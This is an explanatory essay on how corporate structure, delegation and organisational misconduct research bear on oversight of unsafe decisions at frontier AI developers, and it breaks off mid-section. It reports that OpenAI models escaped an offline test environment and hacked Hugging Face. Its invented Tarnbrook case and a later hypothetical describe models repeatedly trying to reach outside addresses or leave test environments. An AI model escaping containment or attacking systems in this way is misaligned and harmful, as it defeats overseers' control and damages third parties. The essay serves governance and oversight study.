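# How corporate structure affects oversight of unsafe decisions in AI development

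## What has to be detected, and by whom

Corporate structure covers who makes a company's decisions, who carries them out, which department reports to whom, and which legal entity employs the staff, owns the computers or signs the contracts. Oversight is the checking of those decisions by people who did not make them. In AI development, overseers can judge a decision only from the information that reaches them, and the company's structure strongly affects which information that is.

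The companies at issue build frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of them. *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the state's law on large AI developers, instead defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training.

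### Making a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. First, developers and data workers collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material. In pre-training, software feeds this material to the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model for use, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Next, engineers combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. The company then deploys the resulting system to its own staff or to customers. Finally, it monitors how the system behaves and updates it.

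Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so there is rarely one finished model that stays unchanged during an inspection. Different firms sometimes handle different stages, and some developers own the chips they use for pre-training while others rent them, so the work is already divided regardless of how a company is legally structured.

### Four decisions that can be unsafe

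The earliest decision to detect is the decision to start a training run or let one continue. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few people inside a company will be eager to stop halfway. Some developers have nonetheless said they would stop. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared three companies' policies and found conditions for halting development if precautions fall short. The decision to continue is probably harder to oversee than the decision to start, because somebody has to allocate chips to begin a run, but it then carries on unless someone intervenes.

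Developers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to test its safety. A model on public sale refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester learns little from a refusal about what the model could do if it complied. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research and development. Because these versions don't refuse, safety depends heavily on how well the test is contained. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI models escaped an offline environment in July 2026, reached the internet and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

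Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It can carry more risk than a customer's use of the same model. Kwon and Casper point out that a company may let an internal system change experimental code or launch training runs, which no outside chatbot can do. Internal deployment may also have no starting date, since an experimental model can gradually become a daily tool without anyone approving the change.

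The word "deploy" does not always include a company's internal use of a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases the term could cover more than public release. But the California Legislature defined deploying as making a model available to a third party, with separate provisions for internal use. A committee whose charter reads "approve all deployments" may therefore have no clear duty to look at a model that hundreds of the company's own engineers use every day.

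Public release is the decision most people picture, and the easiest to see. Companies can reverse only some releases. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

### The overseers and their evidence

Practice varies between companies, but the usual arrangement looks roughly like this.

| Overseer | Normally sees | Relies on |
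|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Test results, the model itself, some logs (automatic records of what the machines did) | Engineers, for the right version and the right logs |
| Review committee | Documents: summaries of tests and a written case for going ahead | The staff who write them |
| Board of directors | Meeting papers and the committee's recommendation | Senior management |
| Outside evaluator | The model, usually for a limited time, and selected documents | The developer, for access |
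| Regulator | Finished products, published reports, summaries, incident notices | The company's disclosures, users, the press |

A review committee may read a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case is useful because it is much easier to read than ten thousand test transcripts, but it is weaker as evidence because the committee depends on what the writer thought worth including. The committee also may not make the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that the chief executive or a delegate decides, informed by an internal safety group's recommendations.

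A board can get a second source of information from internal audit, a unit that examines how the company governs itself and controls risk, and that reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that assurance at AI developers remains largely confined to narrow technical domains. For example, someone may well check whether a model can help build a weapon, but it is less clear who checks whether that result reached the committee before the vote.

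Outside evaluators mostly take part at the developer's invitation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company "may solicit" their input. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 while narrowing the bill.

Regulators have the least access to evidence, and internal deployment reduces it further. A public product generates complaints, press coverage and independent research whether or not the company cooperates. Kwon and Casper argue that an internal system produces none of these signals, so officials cannot independently work out which systems exist or what they can do. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Governance matters most for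 questions of corporate structure, since test scores alone do not show who approved what.

### Departments and legal entities

Within one company, researchers train models, a safety team tests them, an infrastructure group runs the machines, and managers set the release date. This separation can produce what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which division of labour, hierarchy and specialisation keep information from people who need it without anyone having to hide it. But one chief executive has authority over all these departments and can order any of them to hand over a log.

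A business can also divide itself among legal entities. A parent company owns a subsidiary, which has its own directors and accounts. A nonprofit may control a commercial company by appointing its board. A contractor does work for a fee, and a commercial partner sells or hosts the product under an agreement. The California Legislature uses the word "affiliate" for entities that control one another or share a controller, which includes parents and subsidiaries but not independent contractors or partners. An overseer who wants a log from an independent contractor or partner may need a contractual right to it. Different entities can also have different legal duties. OpenAI makes a US company responsible for compliance with the California law and an Irish one for compliance with the European Union's code of practice.

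Dividing work this way doesn't necessarily weaken oversight. Accountants deliberately have one person approve a payment and another send it, so that each can catch the other's errors or misconduct. A subsidiary's engineers may notice something the parent's researchers would rather not see, and a partner may refuse to ship. Whether a division exposes problems or hides them depends on what the separated groups share with each other.

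### Unsafe, against policy, against the law

A decision is unsafe if it exposes people to a risk of serious harm that a careful reviewer, knowing everything the company's staff knew at the time, would have refused to take. Whether the decision actually leads to harm does not affect whether it was unsafe.

A breach of policy is a departure from the company's own rules, above all its safety framework, the published document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. A company can follow a weak framework fully and still release something dangerous. A breach of law can be harmless. For example, SB 53 requires developers to list the languages a new model supports, but omitting Portuguese from the list would not endanger anyone.

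A large AI developer can break the law by violating its own safety framework. California law requires a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million together with its affiliates, to "comply with" the framework it publishes on catastrophic risks. A smaller developer that violated its own framework would not breach that clause.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at the "high" level of cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", so an overseer looking for a breach would first have had to establish what the rule was. OpenAI had also stated at launch that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high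 level and was treating it that way as a precaution. The release could therefore have been safe even if the Midas Project was right about the breach. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

The Hugging Face attack is closer to the reverse case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI anyway, under a general law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, and alleged that the attack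 was "entirely foreseeable". According to the L.A. Times, OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments.

### Occurrence, detection and intent

Corporate structure could make unsafe decisions more common or harder to detect, and either effect may or may not be intended. These are separate questions, but counts of known incidents tend to mix the first two, because the number of known cases is the number that occur multiplied by the share that overseers catch. Suppose one developer makes ten unsafe decisions in a year and overseers catch a fifth of them, while another makes four and overseers catch half. Each has two known cases. A reorganisation that halves a company's known incidents may have reduced its unsafe decisions or only made them harder to detect.

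Detection lag is the time between an unsafe event and when a given overseer learns of it. One event has a different lag for each overseer. The safety team might know within the hour, while a state official who depends on a quarterly summary might wait three months.

Intent is the hardest of the three to establish from outside. Companies create subsidiaries for tax, financing, hiring and local regulation, and an arrangement made for any of those reasons can leave a reviewer without relevant facts. Someone can also choose an arrangement to keep those facts from the reviewer. Intent matters for blame and punishment, but the reviewer lacks the same facts either way.

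### One release at an invented developer

Tarnbrook is a fictional corporate group. Its parent company, Tarnbrook AI, employs the researchers, the chief executive and a small safety team. A subsidiary, Tarnbrook Compute, runs the data centres and keeps the machine logs. A safety committee of five senior staff advises the chief executive, who answers to the parent's board. Ostrey, an unrelated cloud firm, has a contract to sell access to Tarnbrook's next model from 1 June.

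In March the safety team tests a saved copy of the half-trained model and finds its hacking ability below the level at which Tarnbrook's framework requires extra safeguards. Post-training continues for six more weeks, and the model gets better at programming. Nobody repeats the tests, because the schedule lists them as done. The report to the committee has the model's name on the cover and the date of the tested copy on page 14. A committee member could easily mistake it for a report on the model that Tarnbrook is about to release.

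During one March test, with refusals switched off, the model tries several times to reach an outside address. Engineers at Tarnbrook Compute see the traffic, take it for a network fault, block it and close the ticket. This is sensible maintenance, but the engineers don't know what the test is for. The testers never see the traffic, and the ticket stays in the subsidiary's system, where the safety team has no login.

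Meanwhile, researchers have begun to write code with the model, ten of them in April and four hundred by mid-May. Nobody proposes this use, so the committee never considers it. The state's latest quarterly summary predates nearly all of it.

The committee meets on 12 May and recommends release on one condition, a filter that screens every request for help with hacking. The chief executive agrees. The board gets a slide with the words "committee recommends release" and no mention of the condition. An outside evaluator gets five days to test the model on Tarnbrook's own service, with the filter running, and finds little to worry about.

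Ostrey runs the model on its own servers. The filter slows responses, and Ostrey's contract requires only "reasonable safety measures", so its engineers switch the filter on for the public chat service and leave it off for business customers. Tarnbrook monitors its own service, where the filter works. Tarnbrook's public report lists the filter as a safeguard, and an official who reads that report has no reason to ask about Ostrey's settings.

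A reviewer who had the ticket, the test date and Ostrey's settings together would have stopped this release. If Tarnbrook's framework requires the committee's conditions to hold wherever the model runs, the company has also breached its policy, and perhaps SB 53 if its revenue is high enough. Nobody in the story meant any harm, but if the chief executive had heard about the ticket in March and asked that it go no further, the committee, the evaluator and the official would have held exactly the same documents.

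Merging Tarnbrook Compute into the parent would fix at most part of this. The safety team might get its login, but the engineers would still have mistaken the traffic for a fault, and the stale test has nothing to do with legal entities. Ostrey is different because the condition had to be carried over into a contract between two companies, and it was lost in the process.

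## What research on organisational misconduct predicts

Much of the research on organisational misconduct deals with cases like Tarnbrook, where nobody lied to the committee. Organisational misconduct is behaviour by an organisation's members, in their work for it, that breaks laws, rules or professional norms which others have a right to enforce. Scholars have studied it mostly in spaceflight, manufacturing, finance and government. Most of their theories imply that dividing work among more people and units makes unsafe decisions harder to detect. There is also a respectable case that dividing work makes them easier to detect, and accountants have long acted on it.

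In *Organizations Gone Wild* (2010), a review of the field, Greve, Palmer and Pozner count behaviour as misconduct when a "social-control agent", such as a regulator, court or professional body, judges that it crosses a line between right and wrong. In some explanations, people deliberately do wrong after comparing the gain with the chance of punishment. Corporate structure affects that choice by changing the chance of getting caught. Other explanations start from pressure to meet targets, workplace culture or accident, which can lead people to do wrong without deciding to. The best-known theories about structure and detection mostly do not require intent.

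### How a warning loses its meaning on the way up

In *System Effects*, Vaughan distinguishes structural secrecy from individual secrecy, in which people try to keep bad news from senior management. An ordinary hierarchy is enough to produce structural secrecy. The specialist team that does the work holds the raw evidence, decides what it means, and sends up a conclusion with supporting figures. Reviewers at the next level rarely have the time or specialist knowledge to redo the analysis, so they question the argument they are given. They may well find an error in it, but they are much less likely to notice an omission. Their approval then goes up as further support, and after three or four levels one team's judgement looks like the considered view of the whole organisation.

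More paperwork doesn't necessarily help, since a rule that sends every report to everyone can leave each reader with more than they can read.

Vaughan developed the theory from NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 with seven astronauts aboard. She found that everyone at the agency knew about the fault that destroyed the shuttle, but the people responsible for oversight did not know how serious it was. Giving overseers access to the facts is therefore not enough to fix structural secrecy, because they also need to be able to judge them. The Tarnbrook committee, for example, had access to the test date on page 14.

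The specialist team can also misjudge its own evidence, through what Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. When a system behaves differently from what engineers expected, they investigate, find a cause and judge the departure acceptable. If nothing bad follows, they compare the next departure with the one they accepted instead of with their original expectation, and so accept slightly larger departures each time.

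*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) describes three kinds of warning sign that organisations can easily discount. A mixed signal is a warning followed by good news. A weak signal is hard to interpret or looks like a freak event. A routine signal happens so often that it seems to confirm that the engineers understand the system.

Suppose a safety team expects a model never to try to leave its test environment, but one day it tries. The team finds and fixes a badly configured tool, then sees twenty clean runs, so the attempt is a mixed signal. A month later the model tries again after a strange prompt that no one expects to see twice, which makes the second attempt a weak signal. By summer the model tries in every run and the network blocks every attempt. The attempts have become a routine signal, and the team's report lists them under "expected behaviour". Each judgement was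 defensible when the team made it, but a reviewer who joined in summer would find no anomalies in the report.

Organisations can make unsafe decisions without anyone intending to do wrong. Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster was "a mistake, not misconduct", because NASA's managers had followed every launch rule. An auditor who checked only for broken rules would therefore have approved their decision to launch.

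### Rules that people follow and policies that they don't

Donald Palmer, a management professor who co-wrote the 2010 review, goes further and treats wrongdoing as a normal product of organisational life. Misangyi (2014), reviewing Palmer's book *Normal Organizational Wrongdoing*, contrasts this view with the usual approach, which assumes that wrongdoers think rationally and alone, make a distinct decision and want to commit the act. Palmer argues that people sometimes slide into wrongdoing over time, under the influence of those around them, without ever wanting to.

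In *Why is wrongdoing in and by organizations so common?*, Palmer describes how a sensible rule can lead to wrongdoing. A manager sets a standard procedure so that staff don't have to work everything out afresh. The staff follow it without weighing the consequences each time, and their narrow jobs keep most of the consequences out of their sight. Palmer's example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. Lee Iacocca, who launched it, ruled that it should weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000 to make. The car tended to catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Its engineers knew of measures that could have reduced the danger, including one that cost about $11, but left them out because they threatened the cost limit.

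The Ford Pinto is a clear case of a decision being separated from its implementation. Iacocca's rule did not mention fuel tanks, and the engineers had to design the car to a price they had not chosen. Someone looking for the decision to sell a dangerous car would have found only a cost target and a parts list. An AI developer's release date could have a similar effect if each team drops the tests it can't finish in time.

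In Palmer's account, people can do wrong without intending to, though he accepts that some do so deliberately. He also doubts that people can protect themselves simply by questioning their routines. In UC Davis' *Organizational Crime*, he says that if people did this often, "nothing would get done".

A safety rule can also exist on paper and have little effect on the work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (John Meyer and Brian Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt policies and departments partly because regulators, funders and customers expect them. When some of these fit badly with the daily work, managers can keep a policy on the books while letting staff carry on as before, and nobody inspects too closely because everyone assumes good faith. Scholars call this decoupling. It can happen to a policy that managers sincerely meant as well as to one they adopted purely for show.

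*The Dangers of Decoupling* (MacLean and Behnam, 2010) examines a firm whose compliance programme had little to do with how employees worked. Employees could see this, so they stopped taking the programme seriously, and misconduct became routine. Outsiders saw a credible programme and had less reason to look further. MacLean and Behnam call this a "legitimacy façade". This is a single case, but it is worrying for anyone who oversees AI developers mainly by reading their safety frameworks, because a well-written framework might reassure an official about a company where it changes nothing. The official would do better to ask which releases the framework has delayed or altered.

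### Many hands and complex systems

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it becomes hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Because the work is divided, the people who carried out the decision can honestly say they didn't know enough to object, and the people who made it can honestly say they didn't do the harmful thing. Thompson wanted to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew and what they could have done, rather than make the top official answer for everything or treat everyone as equally guilty.

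The problem of many hands can arise without anyone intending it, although someone who expects trouble may find it convenient. It is mostly a problem of assigning blame after the event, but it also affects detection when nobody is responsible for acting on a warning. In the Tarnbrook case, a worried engineer at Ostrey would have had to work out whether to raise the missing filter with Ostrey's lawyers, Tarnbrook's safety team or the committee that had asked for it. Diffusion of responsibility is a related but broader idea, since it also covers people feeling less responsible for the problem themselves.

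In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about technical systems, Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are practically built into certain systems. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators can neither foresee nor easily observe, and one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Several small failures can then combine into a large one without anyone intending it. An extra safety device may prevent some failures, but it is also another part that can interact with the rest. According to Misangyi, Palmer connects this to misconduct by observing that an accident becomes wrongdoing once the authorities label it so.

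Perrow's normal accident theory is about complex systems in which failures spread before people can intervene. It suits a running AI system better than the decision to release one, because automated agents can take a thousand steps before anyone reads the log, while a release committee can nearly always wait a week, even if its members would prefer not to.

### The case for separation

Separation of duties, such as having one person approve a payment and another issue it, is a standard control partly because a dishonest employee then needs an accomplice. The presidential commission on Challenger used similar reasoning. Vaughan recounts that it recommended a safety office with its own funding, outside the part of NASA that managed the budget and the schedule.

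Palmer gives an example of what can go wrong when parts of a company are not separated enough. Bloomberg, the financial data company, told all its staff, including reporters, to contact clients every quarter. It also trained its reporters to use the terminals that clients leased. One reporter began a call by mentioning the client's recent terminal activity, which the client's contract made private. Stricter separation between the newsroom and customer service would have prevented this.

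Anyone who deliberately hides something faces a further difficulty, because accomplices have to communicate and every contact is a potential witness. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner's *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993) examines this problem in price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. According to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*, the judge in the case sent seven executives to jail in February 1961, gave 23 others suspended sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million.

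Baker and Faulkner compared three price-fixing rings. Two of them, in switchgear and transformers, dealt with fairly simple, regular orders. The third, in turbines, dealt with more complicated orders, which gave its participants far more to discuss. The turbine ring was the most centralised, while the switchgear and transformer rings had two tiers, with a buffer between senior and junior members. Open Science ASAP's review of *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* explains that this was surprising because economic theory holds the reverse for lawful businesses, which are said to handle complicated work best by decentralising it and simple work best through a hierarchy.

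The features that raised a participant's odds of conviction fit the idea that secrecy is hard to maintain. Being central to the conspiracy raised the odds most, followed by belonging to a decentralised ring. Being a top executive also raised them in the turbine ring, where complex deals brought senior people into direct contact. So delegating the work probably gave executives some protection without making the scheme safe for those who carried it out. Prosecutors had already uncovered all three rings, so the study can't show which kinds of ring go unnoticed.

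Secrecy also makes misconduct less efficient. Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, used European Commission records to reconstruct the contacts among makers of graphite electrodes. They found a sparse network, and suggest that its organisers may have reduced communication for security. Conspirators who communicate less leave less evidence, but find it harder to coordinate their plans.

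If this carries over to AI development, a plot to hide a dangerous test result across a laboratory, a subsidiary and a cloud partner would be risky, because many technically able people would have to agree on a complicated false story and stick to it. Structural secrecy doesn't carry that risk, because nobody has to coordinate anything for a ticket to sit in a system that the safety team can't log in to. Dividing work between organisations could therefore make deliberate concealment riskier for the people who attempt it, while making honest oversights harder to catch. The protection against deliberate concealment also weakens if so few people know a fact that hiding it takes no coordination.

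### A hundred witnesses, or five

When more people take part, more people might speak up. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people work on a release with a serious problem, and each independently has a 2% chance of recognising and reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^100, about 87%. If the company divides the work so finely that only five of them see enough to recognise the problem, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^5, about 10%.

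The advantage of having more people depends on what each person sees and how willing each is to speak up. The table adds two variations on the same invented case.

| People who see enough | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 87% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% (one in three) | 87% |

A large group can discourage each member from speaking up, since everyone may assume that somebody else will. But the 95 extra witnesses stop adding anything only in the third row, where each person is twenty times less likely to report. Unless diffusion of responsibility is very strong, a hundred informed people should still be more likely than five to produce a report. It is harder to ensure that they are informed. If three employees each know a third of the story, none of them can report all of it until they talk to each other.

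The last row supports having a small review team whose job is to look for problems and who can open the logs themselves. In a team of five, each person might plausibly have a one-in-three chance of finding a problem.

All these figures assume independence, which is doubtful. Colleagues read the same summary, hear the same reassurance from the same manager and may own shares in the same company. If one of them has a mistaken reason for not worrying, the others probably have it too. They also watch each other. Thirty-four people took part in the conference call before Challenger's launch. Vaughan reports that when managers asked whether anyone had more to say, no one spoke up, although some engineers still had objections.

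A shared view can greatly reduce the chance that anyone reports. Suppose that half the time a comforting explanation circulates among the 100 people, and each person's chance of reporting drops to 0.1%. The other half of the time there is no such explanation, and the chance is 3.9%. Each person's average chance is still 2%, but the probability of at least one report is about 10% in the first case and about 98% in the second, which averages to 54%. If all 100 always react alike, the probability is 2%, the same as with one witness.

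Contact between colleagues can also help, because two people who share what they know may recognise a problem that neither would have seen alone. A first report may encourage a second, though by then the overseer already knows about the problem.

### How well AI developers fit

Anyone applying this research to AI developers first has to decide what counts as misconduct. Few binding rules exist, professional standards are unsettled, and each developer writes its own safety framework. A developer's critics and lawyers sometimes read the framework's wording differently, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Palmer defines misconduct by what the authorities label as wrong, but Misangyi notes that Palmer himself calls this definition "something of a moving target". This definition also leaves out behaviour that most people would consider wrong but no authority has yet labelled.

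A change in the law can turn a legal practice into misconduct overnight. Palmer gives the example of a 1950 American statute that made a common kind of corporate acquisition illegal. SB 53 did something comparable for large AI developers in California. Departing from a published safety framework used to be only a broken promise, but it can now be an offence. A researcher who counted offences before and after the change would find an increase even if no company had changed its behaviour.

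Rapid change also makes the theory of normalised deviance harder to apply, because the theory depends on comparing what people accept now with a standard they held before. AI developers often revise their tests and thresholds, and some revisions are improvements. For example, a test that every new model passes easily should probably be dropped. Outsiders may be unable to tell a sensible update from a decline in standards. It would help to know whether the developer changed the threshold before or after a model exceeded it.

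Vaughan herself extended her theory by analogy, and in *NASA Revisited* (2006) she calls the degree of resemblance between two cases "an empirical question". After the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, she compared the two accidents and found that her explanation of the first also fitted the second. This is encouraging, but both accidents happened at the same agency, and applying her explanation to a private software company is a much larger step.

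AI developers strongly resemble NASA in some ways, since specialists at both work with unprecedented technology, expect it to misbehave and feel pressure from a schedule. But AI overseers should find it easier to check an engineer's opinion. A reviewer with access to a model can often repeat a test in an afternoon and read the complete log, whereas NASA could not fly a shuttle a thousand times. If structural secrecy persists at an AI developer, it will result more from decisions about who may see the evidence than from the nature of the evidence.

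There is little direct evidence from AI developers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list fragmented responsibility as one way an organisational failure could start a catastrophe, but they stress that every step of such a pathway needs its own support. Interviews with AI ethics staff are more relevant to decoupling.

### Which predictions survive

The most defensible prediction is that reviewers who depend on a team for their evidence will tend to ratify that team's judgement. The difficulty of defining misconduct doesn't undermine this prediction, because it concerns unsafe decisions whether or not they break a rule. It implies that letting one reviewer run her own tests should achieve more than adding another layer of people who read the same summary. The prediction about decoupling also holds despite that difficulty, at least for developers that publish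 a framework, since the framework gives overseers a written standard to compare the work against.

There is less evidence that bigger or more elaborate organisations behave worse. *Individual and Organizational Antecedents of Misconduct in Organizations* (2008), a survey of employees in companies, nonprofits and government, found that an organisation's compliance practices and ethical climate predicted misconduct, but its size and type did not. The survey was about how much misconduct occurs, though, and a large company with an average amount could still be unusually hard to inspect.

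These theories also do not establish that a boundary between two legal entities hides more than a boundary between two departments. Most of them barely distinguish the two. Misangyi observes that Palmer's explanations all work at the level of the individual, which leaves out parents and subsidiaries. Vaughan's account of NASA comes closest to describing a specific mechanism. NASA handed more of its safety work to contractors to save money, many of its technical experts moved to desk jobs supervising those contractors, and its in-house expertise declined. An AI developer that leaves its safeguards to a cloud partner could likewise have a contractual right to the partner's logs but nobody left on staff who can interpret them.

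## Experiments on people who delegate a harmful choice

In a company, the person who carries out a decision usually has more time or expertise than the person who made it, and often reports to them. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of separating deciding from implementing. Economists have done so in laboratory games, mostly variations on the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the recipient has no say.

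Delegation could change how people behave, whom others blame, or what an observer can find out, but nearly all of these games test only the first two.

### Selfishness through an agent

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided themselves how much to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. This can happen without anyone telling an agent to be stingy, because people who hire repeatedly can keep whichever agent gives away least.

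*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders.

Delegation doesn't always make people less generous, though. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let people choose whether to divide the money themselves or pass the decision to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave away less than the agents did, perhaps because the people most comfortable being selfish saw no need for an agent. If so, an overseer who treated delegation as a warning sign would have missed them.

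### Who pays for an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whom people punish when someone delegates an unfair choice. Their main experiment put 144 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each group, player A could either divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time), or hand the choice to player B, who couldn't refuse it. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gave A and B 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. One receiver, picked at random and told exactly who had done what, could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

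The table shows the average penalties and what A and B have left. The receivers' points do not include the cost of punishing.

| What happens | Points for A / B / each receiver | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses the unfair division | 9 / 9 / 1 | 4.27 | 0.75 | 4.73 | 8.25 |
| A delegates, B chooses the unfair division | 9 / 9 / 1 | 1.31 | 3.96 | 7.69 | 5.04 |
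| A delegates, B chooses the fair division | 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 4.76 | 4.80 |
| A chooses the fair division | 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 4.81 | 4.85 |

The receivers get one point each in both of the first two rows, but A keeps about three points more by delegating, and B loses about three. Delegating is risky for A because B may choose fairly. In the experiment, 40% of the Bs who had the choice chose unfairly, so A could expect 0.4 × 7.69 + 0.6 × 4.76, or about 5.93 points, which is more than A could expect from choosing either division personally. Someone who delegates only to avoid an awkward choice can expect the same number of points.

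Many participants seem to have delegated to avoid punishment. When receivers could punish, 56% of participants in role A delegated, compared with 17% when receivers could not.

In this game, delegation had a large effect on blame but no clear effect on how often groups ended with the unfair division. When receivers could punish, 38% of groups ended with it if A had to decide alone, and 39% if A could delegate. When receivers could not punish, the figures were 65% and 80%, but with about 35 groups in each version, that gap could easily be due to chance.

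In a version with 96 participants and ten rounds, receivers kept punishing mainly B even with practice, and the share of As who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

In another version A could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of being unfair. Receivers then took 2.98 points from A after an unfair roll, compared with 4.64 when A chose unfairly in person. Even a die absorbed some of the blame, then, but a person absorbed much more. (Delegating to an AI system is a different matter again, with its own experiments.)

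Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a version in which A could get the unfair division only by delegating to B. Receivers took 1.53 points from A, hardly more than before, even though delegating could now be taken as a sign that A wanted the unfair division. They did, however, become more lenient towards B.

To explain these penalties, Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility. An observer starts with an estimate of how likely the unfair outcome is before anyone acts. Each person's share of the responsibility is their share of the increase in that probability. With the frequencies from the main experiment, the initial probability is about 39%. Delegating raises it to 40%, and B's unfair choice raises it to 100%. A contributed 1 of the 61 percentage points, so A's share of the responsibility is about 2%.

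The receivers punished A more than that, giving A about a quarter of the two players' total penalties. But the measure still explained 42% of the variation in penalties across the one-shot versions, compared with 21% for a measure based only on how unequal the outcome was and 29% for one based on intentions.

If real overseers reason similarly, whom they blame will depend heavily on what they know about the person given the choice. If A delegated to a B known to be ruthless, the probability of the harmful choice would rise to nearly 100% as soon as A delegated, and most of the responsibility would be A's. An observer who didn't know B's reputation would blame B. So asking an executive why she picked a particular team may be more useful than asking whether she approved its final decision.

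### A middleman with nothing to decide

B had a real choice in that game, so blaming B was somewhat fair. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) found that punishment falls even when the intermediary is completely passive.

In Coffman's main game, the first player has $10 to divide with a recipient but can instead sell the right to divide it to an intermediary. A fourth player sees everything and can reduce only the first player's earnings. Each of the 64 participants played all four roles. The recipient got nothing when the first player kept the $10, and also got nothing when the first player sold the right for $10, because the intermediary then had nothing to share. The fourth player took away an average of $5.22 when the first player kept the money and $4.30 when the first player sold the right for $10.

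That is a drop of about 18%. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, delegating to someone with a real choice cut A's penalty by 69%. The two games differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that a middleman who makes the decision would take more of the blame.

The effect also nearly vanished when the first player made only $7, with penalties of $2.03 for keeping the money and $2.02 for selling the right. And 28 of the 64 participants never punished the direct route more harshly. Those who had sold the right themselves, or later did, seemed more lenient towards others who sold it. The statistical evidence for this is weak, but if it holds, board members who regularly delegate may be too lenient towards others who delegate harmful choices.

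Coffman also reports a null result in a variant about taking money instead of selling a right. Punishers took $4.08 from a first player who made $10 without an intermediary and $3.67 from one who used an intermediary. That difference could easily be due to chance, and at $9 the penalty was slightly higher with an intermediary. In a third game, with 24 participants, using an intermediary reduced the penalty for a $10 profit from $7.67 to $6.38 but made almost no difference at $8 or below. Coffman suggests that people may find taking money more outrageous than keeping it, so using an intermediary could soften their judgement less.

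The economists Zachary Grossman and Regine Oexl came close to independently replicating the main result. In their game, delegating made a fair outcome impossible, so the intermediary could not protect the recipient. People who chose selfishly through the intermediary were still punished less and earned more than those who did so directly, while the intermediary was punished more. A subordinate may therefore take the blame for a decision she had no power to change.

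### One of eight

Responsibility can also spread among people of equal rank. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were healthy animals that laboratories had bred for research and would otherwise have gassed, though participants learned this only afterwards. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice being killed.

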